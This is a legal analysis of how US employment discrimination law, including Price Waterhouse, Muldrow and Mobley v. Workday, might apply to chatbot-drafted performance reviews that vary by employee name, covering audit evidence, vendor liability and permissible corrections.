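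Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the intent standard is unworkable for AI, because complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would let a court infer what a person intended. They think the law has to rely on disparate impact instead. Páez (2021) also thinks it is difficult to prove that someone intentionally trained an algorithm to be biased.

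Several older cases support the opposite view. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of motive critical but added that courts can sometimes infer it from "the mere fact of differences in treatment". A year later, in *Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart*, it ruled against an employer that had no hostility to women but made them pay more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average.

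*Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999) is closer to the insurance company's situation. Kodak laid off a Black employee because of her low performance appraisal scores. A federal appeals court held that she could win if her supervisor had marked her down because of race, even if the supervisor acted on unthinking stereotypes rather than a conscious plan.

Scholars have proposed other ways to address the difficulty of proving intent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites Pauline Kim's argument that Title VII prohibits "classification bias", based on a clause that forbids employers to classify workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Some scholars would also treat an employer's failure to audit its software as initial evidence of intent. This would remove a company's incentive to leave its chatbot untested so that it can say it never knew of a problem.

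The weakness in all these arguments is that people wrote the pension rule and scored the appraisals at Kodak, whereas here a language model writes the evaluations. No court seems to have decided whether a pattern that a model learned from its training text, and that nobody chose, counts as disparate treatment by the employer.

The company's position would be worse if it found a gap and kept using the same instructions. Even then, knowledge may not amount to intent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The plaintiff had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but the court held that awareness of a policy's adverse effects is not enough to show intent. But a company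 that knows its chatbot responds to names knows that the tool treats people differently, not just that a neutral policy has uneven effects.

### Stereotyped comments at Price Waterhouse

The most relevant Supreme Court case on written evaluations is *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Price Waterhouse, an accounting firm, considered 88 people for partnership in one year, and Ann Hopkins was the only woman. She had helped win a $25 million government contract. The firm accepted 47 candidates, rejected 21 and put Hopkins and 19 others on hold.

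Thirty-two partners at Price Waterhouse submitted comments on Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership, of whom 13 supported her and eight opposed her. One called her "macho", another suggested that she "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third advised her to take a course at charm school. The Supreme Court accepted such remarks as evidence that her sex played a part in the decision on her candidacy. Four justices reasoned that an employer who acts on the belief that a woman cannot or must not be aggressive is acting on the basis of sex.

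A generated review would rarely refer openly to race or sex. If it calls Lakisha "helpful to new colleagues", a reader could not tell whether her race or sex affected the wording. A paired test could provide evidence that it did by showing that the model uses such phrases more often under her name than under other names. Hopkins's lawyers could not run that experiment, because nobody could ask the partners to evaluate an otherwise identical man.

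Hopkins's evaluators were partners in the firm that made the decision, whereas a chatbot only supplies text to people who may have no bias of their own. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about bias against military service, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a supervisor's report, motivated by bias and intended to harm an employee, leads someone else to dismiss that employee. Because liability still depends on the supervisor's motive, the case does not settle how to establish motive when a chatbot wrote the evaluation.

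Two years after *Price Waterhouse*, Congress changed the rules for cases in which an employer has both lawful and unlawful reasons for a decision. An employee now wins if race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors contributed. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still order it to change its practices and pay legal fees, but cannot award damages or a promotion. This could easily happen to Lakisha, because the committee might have passed her over for her two late reports whatever the rest of the review said.

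### How much harm, and who can claim it

For years, many courts dismissed disparate treatment claims over workplace changes they considered too minor. The Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). The police department had moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow out of its intelligence division. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule and an unmarked car she could take home. The Court held that an employee must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant.

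If Lakisha misses a small bonus or a place on a shortlist because of a weaker review, that harm would probably be enough under *Muldrow*. If nobody acts on the review, her claim is much less certain, because not every difference in wording is a violation and she still has to show that a term or condition of her job got worse.

The same rules protect White people and men. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued the Ohio Department of Youth Services after it gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian colleague, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. Because Ames belonged to a majority group, the lower courts also required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement.

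If the chatbot favours women and minority employees, as models generally did in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, a White employee named Greg can use a paired test just as Lakisha could. The company could not defend the gap by arguing that it offsets bias elsewhere.

### Testers and invented employees

Housing groups have long sent pairs of testers to landlords and then sued. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), an estate agent told a Black tester that no apartments were available and a White tester that some were. The Supreme Court allowed the Black tester to sue, although she had never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing and the agent had lied to her. The White tester had been told the truth and could not sue on that basis.

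Courts disagree about whether job testers can sue. In 1994, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected claims by testers who had visited an employment agency, partly because they could not show that they were likely to suffer the same treatment again. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), another appeals court let two Black testers sue under Title VII even though they did not want the jobs. That decision may be weaker today because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a person can sue in federal court over a violation of the law only if they suffered a concrete harm from it.

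An invented employee has an even weaker claim than a tester. The Black tester in *Havens* was a real person who was lied to. When a researcher asks a chatbot to review a fictitious Lakisha Washington, nobody receives the bad review or loses a promotion, and the researcher isn't injured either. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create a right to sue by choosing to spend money opposing a defendant's conduct, so a civil rights organisation probably could not sue on the basis of what it spent on the audit.

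The results can still serve as evidence for someone who does have an injury. Courts have relied on testers' evidence in housing cases brought by real home-seekers, and they could rely on a paired test in a case brought by a real employee.

### What an audit could add to a real case

A published audit could help an employee start a case, because a complaint only has to make discrimination plausible. In *Mobley*, the court gave some weight to academic research on biased algorithms when it let the disparate-impact claims proceed. An audit of the same model on a similar task would be more specific than that research.

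To prove the case, the employee would need a test of her own review. In the earlier estimate of promotion effects, a criticism appeared in 14% of drafts under Black names and 10% under White names. If a Black name never prevents a criticism, then 4 of every 14 Black employees with a criticism in their review (about 29%) have it because of their name. A civil claim must be shown to be more likely true than not, so this average would not be enough to prove any one employee's case.

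Her expert could instead run her actual notes through the same version of the chatbot. Suppose the criticism appears in 60% of the drafts under her name and 20% of those under comparable White names. On the same assumption, there is a two-thirds chance that her name caused the criticism. She would still need evidence that the committee considered the criticism. The company could challenge the test if the expert had used different instructions or poorly matched names, since federal courts admit expert evidence only if it rests on reliable methods.

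A plaintiff may not be able to get the company's or the vendor's own tests, which makes independent tests more valuable. In May 2026, a judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose this protection by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data.

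### *Mobley v. Workday*

The employer is the most obvious defendant in a case about a generated review, and it cannot avoid liability under Title VII by delegating its decisions. The manager who signed the review is usually not personally liable under Title VII. *Mobley* is the main test of whether the software supplier can also be liable.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

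Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She reasoned that without this theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would have no intent because it would not know, and the vendor would not be an employer. Since Mobley, the plaintiff, had not shown that Workday intended to discriminate, only his disparate-impact claims survived.

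In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. In March 2026, she held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she allowed claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That seems to be the latest significant ruling.

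On November 10, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

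No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The company calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### Whether the maker of a drafting tool is an agent

Lin distinguished Workday from the makers of ordinary office software. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects the older ones, the software's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. A chatbot that drafts reviews falls between a spreadsheet and Workday's screening tools. It selects what to emphasise about an employee, and evaluating employees is traditionally the employer's job, but the chatbot does not decide who gets promoted.

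Chang would decide whether a software maker is an agent by how much weight its tool has in the decision. If recruiters are free to reject the tool's recommendations but almost never do, Chang would treat the maker as an agent. By contrast, Chang argues that a journalist remained the decision-maker in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won. The journalist got false statements from ChatGPT and recognised within about 90 minutes that they were false.

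Under this test, the chatbot's maker would probably not be an agent if managers check each draft against their notes and rewrite it. The case against the maker would be stronger if managers sign nearly every draft unchanged and the committee relies on them. The maker of a product sold for performance reviews also seems easier to sue than the developer of a general chatbot, who may not know that anyone uses it that way. Chang excludes developers who publish a model for employers to run themselves, because the employer has delegated nothing to them.

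These are one scholar's proposals, and no appeals court has yet ruled on the agency theory in *Mobley*. A vendor could object that it is not the employer's agent, because an agent normally works under the employer's control and employers cannot see how the software reaches its results. Chang replies that employers keep enough control if they can reconfigure the tool, overrule it or cancel the contract.

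California law may reach further. In the June 2026 ruling, Lin held that Workday could be directly liable for what it did from its California headquarters, even if the applicants lived elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Several leading AI developers are also based in California. An employee in another state might therefore be able to sue one of them under California law, but she would still have to show that it acted as her employer's agent.

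Even if the agency argument succeeded, it would not establish intent. If neither the insurance company nor the chatbot's maker knew that the model responded to names, Lakisha would probably have to rely on disparate impact claims against both.

### Legal limits on corrections

Title VII's ban on adjusting test results by race or sex limits how the insurance company can correct a gap in its reviews. Congress added the ban in 1991, along with one on different cutoff scores, after public employment offices had ranked job-seekers' aptitude scores only against those of others of the same race. If the company turned its reviews into scores and added points for Black employees, it would probably break this rule. Written reviews may not count as test results, but using kinder wording only for Black employees would still be disparate treatment.

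*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, limits what an employer can do after seeing test results. No Black candidate had scored high enough on the city's exam for an immediate promotion. The 17 White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who sued had studied for months, and the city had announced the exam's rules in advance.

Hiding names or changing the chatbot's instructions for everyone is much safer, since no employee gets a benefit because of race or sex. Hiding names would also protect the company from a claim like Greg's, because it would remove a gap in favour of women or minority employees.

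The company would have a racial purpose in one sense, since it wants to stop the model from responding to race. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that this purpose does not automatically make a correction discriminatory, because current law does not require special justification for every race-conscious effort to reduce bias. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) supports a compromise in which developers use information about race while training a system but hide it from the system when it makes decisions. But Banks and colleagues fear that the Supreme Court's increasingly colour-blind reading of the Constitution threatens the legality of even voluntary attempts to choose a model with smaller racial disparities.

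If the company finds a gap in finished reviews before the committee meets, it can still redraft all the reviews. Once the committee has chosen whom to promote, cancelling the promotions would look much more like New Haven's decision. The company would then need strong evidence that the names had affected the reviews, and a paired test on the real notes would be better evidence than the racial makeup of the promotion list.
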